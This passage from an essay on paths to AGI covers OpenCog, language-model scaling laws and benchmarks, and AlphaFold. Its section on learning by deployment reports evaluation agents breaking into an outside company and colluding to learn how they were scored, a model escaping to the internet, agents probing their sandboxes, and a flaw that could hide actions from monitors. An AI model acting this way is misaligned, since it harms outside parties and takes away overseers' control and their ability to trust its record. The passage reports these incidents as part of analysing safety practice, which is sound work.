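An early roadmap from OpenCog began with an agent in a simulated world that could hold a simple conversation in English about what it saw there. Another version listed an "artificial toddler" as the stage after the basic components, and a later one gave 2019–2021 as the date for full human-level AGI.

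| Period | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 2007–2008 | Virtual dogs learned new behaviours by imitation and reward, and responded to simple commands and questions |
| 2009–2010 | Preliminary experiments with a small humanoid robot, with a very crude link between OpenCog and the robot's senses and movements |
| 2012 | Work began on characters that learn to build steps and shelters in a world inspired by the game Minecraft |
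| 2013 | The software that turned OpenCog's knowledge into English worked only for simple sentences |
| 2021 | The date for human-level AGI passed without one |

Goertzel says the virtual dogs were not nearly as intelligent as real ones. The most practical successes came from separate components, which companies used to analyse language, biological data and financial markets. In 2007 he had noticed that Novamente's customers needed fairly simple tools, and that none wanted to pay for the long job of building a general system. So the money mostly supported work on individual parts, which provides the least evidence about whether the whole design is right. *From here to AGI*, a later roadmap by Goertzel and Yu, describes complex AGI architectures in general as "partially implemented and inadequately tested".

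Lack of money reasonably explains part of the delay, because the team was always small. But it can also excuse any result, since no budget was ever large enough to settle the question. The estimates were probably also far too low. In 2012 Goertzel thought a system like CogPrime would need at least dozens of person-years of expert work. Even the small seL4 kernel took about 25 person-years, including its proof.

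### Hyperon and language models

In the early 2020s the developers began to rewrite OpenCog from scratch as Hyperon. It has its own language, MeTTa, whose programs are part of the graph, so one method can inspect and change another's code. Hyperon can also spread the graph over many computers. SingularityNET, the network for AI services that Goertzel leads, released an early test version in 2024. As of 2026, the published results seem to be mostly tools and small demonstrations, with no public test of the complete design on anything like the blocks task. The rewrite addresses speed and ease of programming, but it is still unclear whether cognitive synergy works on hard problems.

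Language models have meanwhile become useful across a wide range of tasks without a design like CogPrime. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) argues that improving them step by step is not a practical route to human-level AGI with realistic amounts of computing power. He considers them narrow systems that look general to individual users because their narrow field covers much of what people have put on the internet. He thinks they generalise poorly to situations quite unlike anything in that material.

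He illustrated this in an interview from the time of GPT-3, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*. A language model was asked how to get a large table through a small door. A table saw is a saw built into a flat work surface, but the model suggested using one as if it were a saw for cutting up tables. Goertzel argued that the model had relied on a superficial connection between the words, even though its training text must have included descriptions of the tool.

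Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind and are much better at reasoning in several steps, another weakness he listed in 2023. He expected particular abilities to improve and based his argument on the overall pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so it is hard to say how much improvement would prove him wrong. He would clearly be wrong, though, if a language-model system learned to do all the mental work that people can do. By his definition, such a system can include other software, as long as the language model coordinates everything and contributes most of the intelligence.

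Goertzel thinks that language models could be an important component of an AGI, and his 2023 paper discusses a version of Hyperon with a part that resembles one. That part would let Hyperon handle language much better than OpenCog did, but it would make the design harder to judge, because most of a good result might come from the language model. Testers would have to compare the combined system with the language model alone, giving both the same amount of computing power.

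## Scaling language models: engineering by trial and measurement

CogPrime's designers had to decide which kinds of memory and reasoning a mind needs. Developers of large language models let training determine most of this. They choose a network that can learn, an objective broad enough to reward many abilities, and a measure of success. Then they enlarge the network, see what improves and adjust the rest. They don't need to know how the finished system thinks, and so far nobody knows in any detail. Even a small model has some abilities, so developers get evidence at every size, whereas Goertzel expected little from CogPrime until nearly all of it worked.

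### From predicting text to solving problems

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The model gives every possible token a probability. The training software then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If p were always 50%, the loss would be 0.69. Almost any knowledge helps to predict some text. For example, a model predicts the last line of a calculation best if it can do the calculation.

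A pretrained model continues text, but it doesn't reliably try to solve a user's problem. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) gave a model 48 mathematics problems at a time and had it write 16 answers to each. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The software subtracts the average, 0.25, so each correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. It then makes the model more likely to write the high-scoring answers. If all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

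This training also encourages the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which uses more computation for each question. A model that reasons at greater length can try several approaches and drop the ones that fail. Suppose it solves a programming problem on 20% of its attempts, and it can run tests that reliably recognise a correct program. If the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of solving the problem within ten attempts. Without the tests, it would have to guess which attempt was right. Models have probably improved so quickly in mathematics and programming partly because software can check much of the work.

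### The Chinchilla formula

Developers can usually afford only one attempt at their largest training run, so they experiment with small models and extrapolate. The best-known rule for doing this comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

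N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other terms are the extra loss from limits on the network's size and the amount of text.

At the time, companies were building ever larger models but training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. The formula implied that this was wasteful. To test it, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computing as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data:

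| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Gopher's shortage of training data outweighed the small benefit of its size. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test and, because it was smaller, also took less compute to run.

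The constants were slightly wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the published constants worse. Their version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, so Chinchilla is still better, but by less than half the original margin. The correction also removed a contradiction. The 2022 constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness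 of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the reported model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used.

Many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users may save money by training a smaller model for longer.

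The formula is much less reliable for long extrapolations. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training results from earlier work and looked for other curves that fitted them at least as well as the one the standard method returned. They picked the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves at 300 times the largest training run. The curves' estimates of the computing needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Better curve-fitting software would narrow that range, but on artificial data two nearly perfect fits still differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's errors grow as the gap between the small runs and the large one widens. A company can correct such errors as it goes if it increases its computing threefold at a time, but it knows far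 less about what performance to expect from a much bigger jump.

### What the loss leaves open

Even if developers could forecast the loss perfectly, they would not know which abilities a model will have. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in one skill can have little effect on it. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 99%. The model has learned to add, but its loss has fallen by less than 0.0005.

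Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of 14.4% for the correct token, only slightly above Gopher's 13.6%. But Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. In college mathematics, however, Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher, 32% to 37%.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study and finds only 18 on which performance improved smoothly as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. The data came from academic experiments, so companies that choose their tests carefully may do better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports the more encouraging result that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities when trained on the same data. But this helps more with comparing two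 existing models than with predicting what a better one will do.

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling law, which measures success at tasks directly. Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling. C is the computing used so far, C_mid is the amount needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30%, the ceiling is 61%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. After 100,000 GPU-hours it solves 58%. Ten times as much computing raises the share only to 61%.

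Spending more therefore stops helping unless someone finds a way to raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise numbers in the network's last layer. They also found that methods that look better in short runs can be worse in long ones, and describe the field as still "more art than science". However, their curve predicted the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computing they were based on, but forecasts in programming and planning were less reliable.

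### How far it has come

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating this time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
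| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's January 2026 table. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

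A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a worker for two days. If its chance of completing a task of length t is 1/(1 + t/h), where h is the horizon, it would complete 80% of four-hour tasks but would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than ten minutes. METR's tasks are also mostly technical, with clear goals, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. As of early October 2026, METR had not published a figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model.

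*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that when Astra does not write out its reasoning, its 50% horizon on a different set of tasks is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because the tasks are nearly too easy for Astra, but it suggests that the recent gains do not come only from longer reasoning.

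ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, based the test on his definition of intelligence. The player has to work out the rules and goals of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

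On the same day in September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the test as saturated. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The higher score is still a real result, because a finished product includes such software, but it doesn't show how much of the skill would carry over to tasks that need a different kind of memory.

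FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. When the research institute Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Astra, a general model rather than a specialised mathematics system, scored 97.6% on the new set in September and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

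These results are strong evidence that the strategy works much better than most experts expected. They also leave developers with two fewer useful benchmarks, because models came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 after six months and on FrontierMath Tier 4 after fourteen. The strategy depends on knowing which changes help, but the tasks that are still hard for models, such as running a research programme for a year, are slow and expensive to score.

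### The case that scaling will not suffice

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued that text leaves out most of what a child learns by looking at and handling things. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models answered such questions correctly within about a year.

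LeCun also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, that probability is 37% after 1,000 tokens and practically zero after 10,000. Yet models now solve problems with chains of reasoning far longer than 10,000 tokens. The formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake, but reinforcement learning rewards models that go back and do so.

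LeCun's claim about physical skill has held up better, since no language model can run a robot that does housework as well as a person. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company to build world models. One of his earlier systems, Meta's V-JEPA 2, converts video into an abstract description and learns to predict how that description will change, rather than predicting every pixel. A robot using it compares the predicted results of several possible movements and picks the movement whose result is closest to its goal. Meta's researchers trained the system on over a million hours of video. It then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to learn to pick up and move unfamiliar objects. These tasks are simple, and it is unclear how well the method will work on harder ones.

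Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is a more surprising critic, because supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. It argued that general methods that use more computing eventually beat hand-designed knowledge. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that language models learn to imitate what people say and have no goal of their own, so they cannot find out from experience whether an action was right. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems partly answers this by giving the model a goal and a result. It doesn't answer his other objection, that a model stops learning once developers release it. Someone usually has to feed a language model notes about last month's mistakes, which a new employee would remember. Sutton's proposed alternative, OaK, would learn continually and set its own subgoals, but it relies on continual-learning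 methods that don't yet work reliably.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Results since then make that hard to defend as a forecast of what language models could do. He can reply that the strongest systems are no longer pure neural networks, since they run programs and use other software, and AlphaProof pairs a network with a formal proof checker. This is close to the hybrid of networks and explicit rules that he recommends. His complaint about reliability also still holds, and no system has passed one of the tests for AGI he proposed in 2022, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.

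In the AAAI survey, 76% of researchers doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. They have not been proved wrong, but their answers are harder to interpret now because they were judging the methods of early 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning was quite new. If large-scale reinforcement learning counts as scaling, their doubts look weaker than they did. If it counts as a new idea, they may have been right that scaling the existing methods would not be enough, but wrong if they thought the missing ideas would take long to find.

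A more practical objection is that the recent pace requires too much computing to sustain. Khatri and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model of early 2025, used only 3.75% as much computing as its pretraining. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would have added about a third to the total computing. A further tenfold increase would have multiplied that total by about 3.5. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. A slowdown would be hard to detect from the time horizons, because the test is now too easy for the strongest models.

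### Learning by deployment

OpenAI has long argued that developers should release increasingly capable systems step by step, so that they and the public can learn from problems while the stakes are low. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that competition will push companies to give AI systems increasing autonomy. Even if a company intends to keep people in control, he argues, customers will remove them from any process that runs faster without them. If so, developers can learn little from safe use of this year's product about how people will use next year's.

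The first serious test came before deployment, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Like the Darwin machine's descendant that removed the markers, the agents had treated the score as the goal, but this time their actions harmed an outside company.

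Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and moved resources to safety. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. By then the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that the whole field should control its pace.

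During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it found no way out that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

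OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company found a fault by testing and gave up a product because of it, which is how trial and measurement should work, but this case cannot show how many faults the tests missed.

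OpenAI has called for developers to present safety cases before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries. A safety case requires less than the guarantees Dalrymple and colleagues want, because it can combine tests, monitoring and expert judgement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers justify developing a system as well as deploying it.

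It is difficult to argue that a model will be safe to train. An engineer can calculate the load a bridge will carry, but a developer would have to make the argument about a model that does not exist yet, and scaling laws predict its loss, not whether it will be able to break out of its environment. The developer could instead argue that the environment would contain even a much more capable model, or could stop at intervals during training to test for dangerous abilities. Frequent stops would help only if the tests covered the right abilities and the model did not behave differently when it recognised a test.

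### Are the errors small enough to learn from?

So far, companies have survived these failures and repaired the damage. The July attack led to tighter controls, and OpenAI contained the September incident much sooner. Each failure also exposed weaknesses that engineers could fix, which theorists could not say of many of the problems in MIRI's programme.

The record on noticing errors is worse. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as far back as April. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could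 have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the repairs. Developers can't use trial and error to correct failures they don't notice, and more capable agents would be better at hiding them.

OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If each of these was a separate incident and none did irreversible harm, then by the same reasoning as for the self-driving car, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such incidents are catastrophic. That is not very reassuring, because at a rate of 3%, a hundred incidents a year would include about three catastrophes. The limit also holds only if future models behave like present ones, and developers are training them to be more capable.

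## AlphaFold and the case for narrower problems

Developers of language models build something that can attempt almost any task, then find out what it does well. Researchers can also start from the other end. They pick a task that matters, agree on how to score it and build a system for that task alone. The score soon shows whether a change helped, and the result may be useful even if nobody ever builds AGI. (Some people also prefer narrow systems because they seem safer, which is a separate argument.)

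Most of the field turned to narrower tasks after its early general programs disappointed. The General Problem Solver, one such program from the late 1950s, broke a goal into smaller goals until simple rules could deal with each. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, say that it solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but never learned anything. In the 1980s the Cyc project set out to write down all of common sense as logical statements. It produced a useful database, but entering the knowledge took so much work that the project moved away from its original aim.

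*What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, by Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, quotes a well-known textbook that says AI adopted the scientific method when it turned to manageable problems. By the textbook's account, researchers began to build on existing theories, support their claims with theorems or experiments, and prefer real applications to toy examples. Wang and his co-authors want the field to return to general intelligence, and they see the same change as a retreat into ordinary computer science.

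### Against AGI as the field's guiding goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a newer version of the argument for specific goals, directed at the term "AGI" itself. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they describe six traps that make it hard for researchers to choose good goals, and they think talk of AGI makes each one worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
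| --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion of Consensus | People share a word and assume that they share a goal | Articles about "AGI" that never say which definition they mean |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague terms lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Calling it "imagination" when a model links objects to their visual context |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | A choice about values passes for a technical one | Definitions of "universal intelligence" such as Legg and Hutter's |
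| Goal Lottery | Money, fashion or luck selects the goal | OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work |
| Generality Debt | Developers call a system general and put off deciding what it is for | A system for "any environment" has no normal conditions to test it in |
| Normalized Exclusion | The people affected, and experts in other fields, have no say | A reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that ties AGI to $100 billion in profits |

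They want researchers to state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals instead of one, and involve more people in choosing them. Most computing power now goes to AGI, and they would divide it more evenly. A field with many goals could still include some work on general systems, so this isn't quite an argument for narrow AI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that researchers should keep AGI as the goal and just define it better, though they admit that they can't rule it out. They think a field this broad is better off with several goals, whereas people often want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field. They also expect the word to attract hype however carefully anyone defines it.

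The lack of an agreed definition of AGI makes it hard to tell how close we are to it, but has been much less of an obstacle to engineering. Language-model developers have made rapid progress by working towards hundreds of specific tests. Specific goals can also be badly chosen. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves complain that researchers chase top scores on benchmarks that are a poor guide to real use. A narrow goal helps only if the score is hard to fake and achieving a high one is useful.

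### The protein problem

Predicting protein structure met both conditions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take years. In 2020 public databases held about 180 million sequences and only about 170,000 structures, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). The sequence should determine the shape, so a computer could in principle predict the shape from the sequence. It can't do this by trying every possibility, because a typical protein has an estimated 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes.

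In the early 1990s several groups seemed to be making rapid progress in predicting protein structures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that some of them may have "predicted" structures they already knew. In 1994 a group of scientists therefore started CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers give each team the sequences of about 100 proteins whose structures nobody has published. Assessors compare the predictions with laboratory results, without knowing which team made which prediction.

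The first results were poor, and progress almost stopped between 2002 and 2016. DeepMind won in 2018 with the first version of AlphaFold, though it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. DeepMind returned in 2020 with a completely different system, AlphaFold 2.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

The most important clue comes from evolution. Related proteins in different species usually keep the same shape even when their sequences differ greatly. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may no longer fit together unless the other becomes smaller. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. But positions can also change together without touching, and for years biologists could not reliably tell the two cases apart. From about 2010 they did much better by analysing all the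 pairs at once, and later by using neural networks.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a network that uses this clue and builds the structure as well. It works roughly as follows:

1. Software searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. It also looks for known structures of similar proteins, which help but aren't necessary.
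2. The network sets up two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each amino acid in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids.
3. A series of 48 blocks updates both tables. Correlated changes in the sequences improve the estimates for pairs, and the pair estimates affect how the network reads the sequences.
4. Another part of the network treats each amino acid as a loose piece that it can move and rotate. All the pieces start at the same point. The chain may break for a while, so that the network can adjust every part at once.
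5. The network takes its own result as a new input and repeats the process, for four passes in all.

The designers also built some geometry into the third step. If A and B are 5 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) apart and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. The network therefore updates its pair estimates in triangles, which makes it easier to learn which sets of distances can exist in three dimensions. The network found the final structure of one easy protein within the first few blocks, but it kept rearranging the pieces of a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 until nearly the end of the last pass.

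AlphaFold learned from the public archive of known structures. The developers then had a trained version predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the ones it was confident about, and used them to train a new network from scratch. The main training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, a tiny amount of computing by the standards of today's language models.

AlphaFold's accuracy falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than 100 adds little. When Jumper and colleagues removed either of two large databases of environmental sequences, the average score fell by less than one point. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, mostly because of large drops on a few proteins.

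### The score in 2020

CASP's main score is the global distance test. Software lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far each amino acid is from its true position. The score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. If the four percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85. Lupas and colleagues say that a score of about 20 is close to random and about 50 means that the overall shape is right. The organisers informally treat about 90 as competitive with laboratory methods.

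AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) reports that about two thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions scored above 90. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

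One assessor remarked that the unnamed group was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Lupas's laboratory could check this with a protein whose structure nobody knew, so nobody could have leaked the answer to DeepMind. The laboratory had X-ray measurements of the protein but had been unable to work out its structure from them for almost ten years. With AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point, it solved the structure easily.

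Whether this "solved" protein folding depends on what people wanted to know. AlphaFold 2 predicts one shape for a single protein chain. It doesn't show how the chain folds into that shape or how the protein moves as it works. But even a fixed shape was very useful. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that after decades of laboratory work, biologists had structures for only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. A free database now has predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

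### Successors

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. It is less accurate on structures unlike those in its training data, a serious weakness in the search for new kinds of medicine. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a system called IsoDDE. The company claims that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar cases. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated these results.

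In May 2026 researchers at Biohub, a research institute in California, released the protein-folding model ESMFold2 and 1.1 billion predicted protein structures. They say ESMFold2 predicts complexes of interacting proteins better than AlphaFold 3. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) interviewed other scientists for *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*. Those scientists were impressed, but one wondered how well the model handles proteins very different from known ones.

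By then DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, he told Randolph that the company had chosen a problem where it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. A team working on AGI could hardly show that it had finished, because people would still be arguing about the definition of AGI.

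### How many problems are like this one?

AlphaFold 2 depended on several favourable conditions:

- The input contains most of the information needed to find the answer.
- Laboratories had already collected enough correct answers to learn from.
- Billions of related sequences were available as further evidence.
- A blind contest gave everyone the same trustworthy score.
- The answers are useful even if nobody understands how the network finds them.

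Collecting the data took by far the most work. The archive covered about 100,000 different proteins in 2021. If each took one person only six months, the total was 50,000 person-years, mostly at public expense. DeepMind developed AlphaFold in about four years, but its quick success depended on this much slower work.

Weather forecasting meets most of the conditions, since there are decades of measurements and each forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather. Board games and formal mathematics also meet them, because software can check a win or a proof, which lets a system produce its own training examples.

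Drug development is harder. A protein's structure helps chemists choose a molecule, but a clinical trial takes years and yields little data about why a drug failed. The Pharma Letter reported in August 2026 that no one had yet tested any of Isomorphic's molecules in people. Even within structural biology, Moult says that predicting how proteins switch between shapes is far from solved. In teaching or management, people don't agree on what a good result is, and they would have to settle that before they could run a contest like CASP.

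Probably only a minority of important problems are ready for a system like AlphaFold, but people can create some of the missing conditions. A funder who wants progress on a narrow problem may do better to pay for measurements and a blind test than for another algorithm. The slow progress in brain emulation also suggests this.

### Do narrow advances add up?

Pennachin and Goertzel argue that solving narrow problems one by one contributes less to general intelligence than most researchers believe, because the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind. A chess program, for example, can play very well by searching millions of positions, but the same method is little help in a conversation. Similarly, Wang and colleagues think researchers make AGI harder to achieve by studying lifelong learning, learning from one example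 and the transfer of skills as separate topics.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each, provides some evidence. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for most other kinds of problem. In 2025 it entered Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general language model.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
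| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 28 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |
| Medal standard | Silver, one point below gold | Gold, exactly on the threshold |
| Problems solved | 4 | 5 |
| Form of the problems | People translated them into formal language | Ordinary English |
| Time | From under a minute to three days per problem | Within the contest's limit of 4.5 hours for three problems |

An experimental language model from OpenAI also scored 35 in 2025, though three former medallists graded its answers instead of the contest's own markers.

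Combining the 2024 systems helped to a limited extent. AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem and AlphaProof solved three others, but neither could solve the two combinatorics problems, and combining them didn't change that. The general model didn't need a separate system for geometry or a person to translate the problems.

This comparison is imperfect. The problems were different, and AlphaProof solved the hardest one of 2024, which only five contestants solved, whereas both language models failed on the hardest one of 2025. Deep Think also had extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general advice about olympiad problems. Specialised systems had improved as well, and Harmonic's Aristotle produced formal proofs for five of the 2025 problems. The results show that a general model can catch up with specialised ones in a field where answers can be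 checked, but they do not show that specialisation had stopped working.

Researchers have moved ideas between narrow and general systems much more easily than they have combined the systems. AlphaProof used a learning method from DeepMind's game-playing programs, and a language model translated its training problems into formal language. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, a technique from language processing. So Pennachin and Goertzel seem right that a collection of narrow programs doesn't amount to a general one. But a researcher who solves a narrow problem may discover a method that someone else needs for a general system.

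Specialised systems still lead on protein structure. AlphaFold 3, IsoDDE and ESMFold2 are all purpose-built, and a chatbot cannot replace them by reasoning in words about where thousands of atoms should go, but it can use them. Exame's *Corrida entre DeepMind, Anthropic e Meta vai além dos chatbots* (2026) describes Claude Science, in which Anthropic gives its general assistant access to more than 60 scientific databases and tools. Narrow systems may contribute to general ones mainly as tools that a general system can use.

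DeepMind seems to be moving in the same direction. Exame's *Google DeepMind desfaz equipe premiada com Nobel para reforçar aposta em IA* (2026) reports that the company used to organise scientists around a single problem but now builds systems on Gemini to help with many kinds of research. This is weak evidence that general systems are the better investment, because DeepMind is also under pressure to keep up with its competitors.

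### Misuse and abstention

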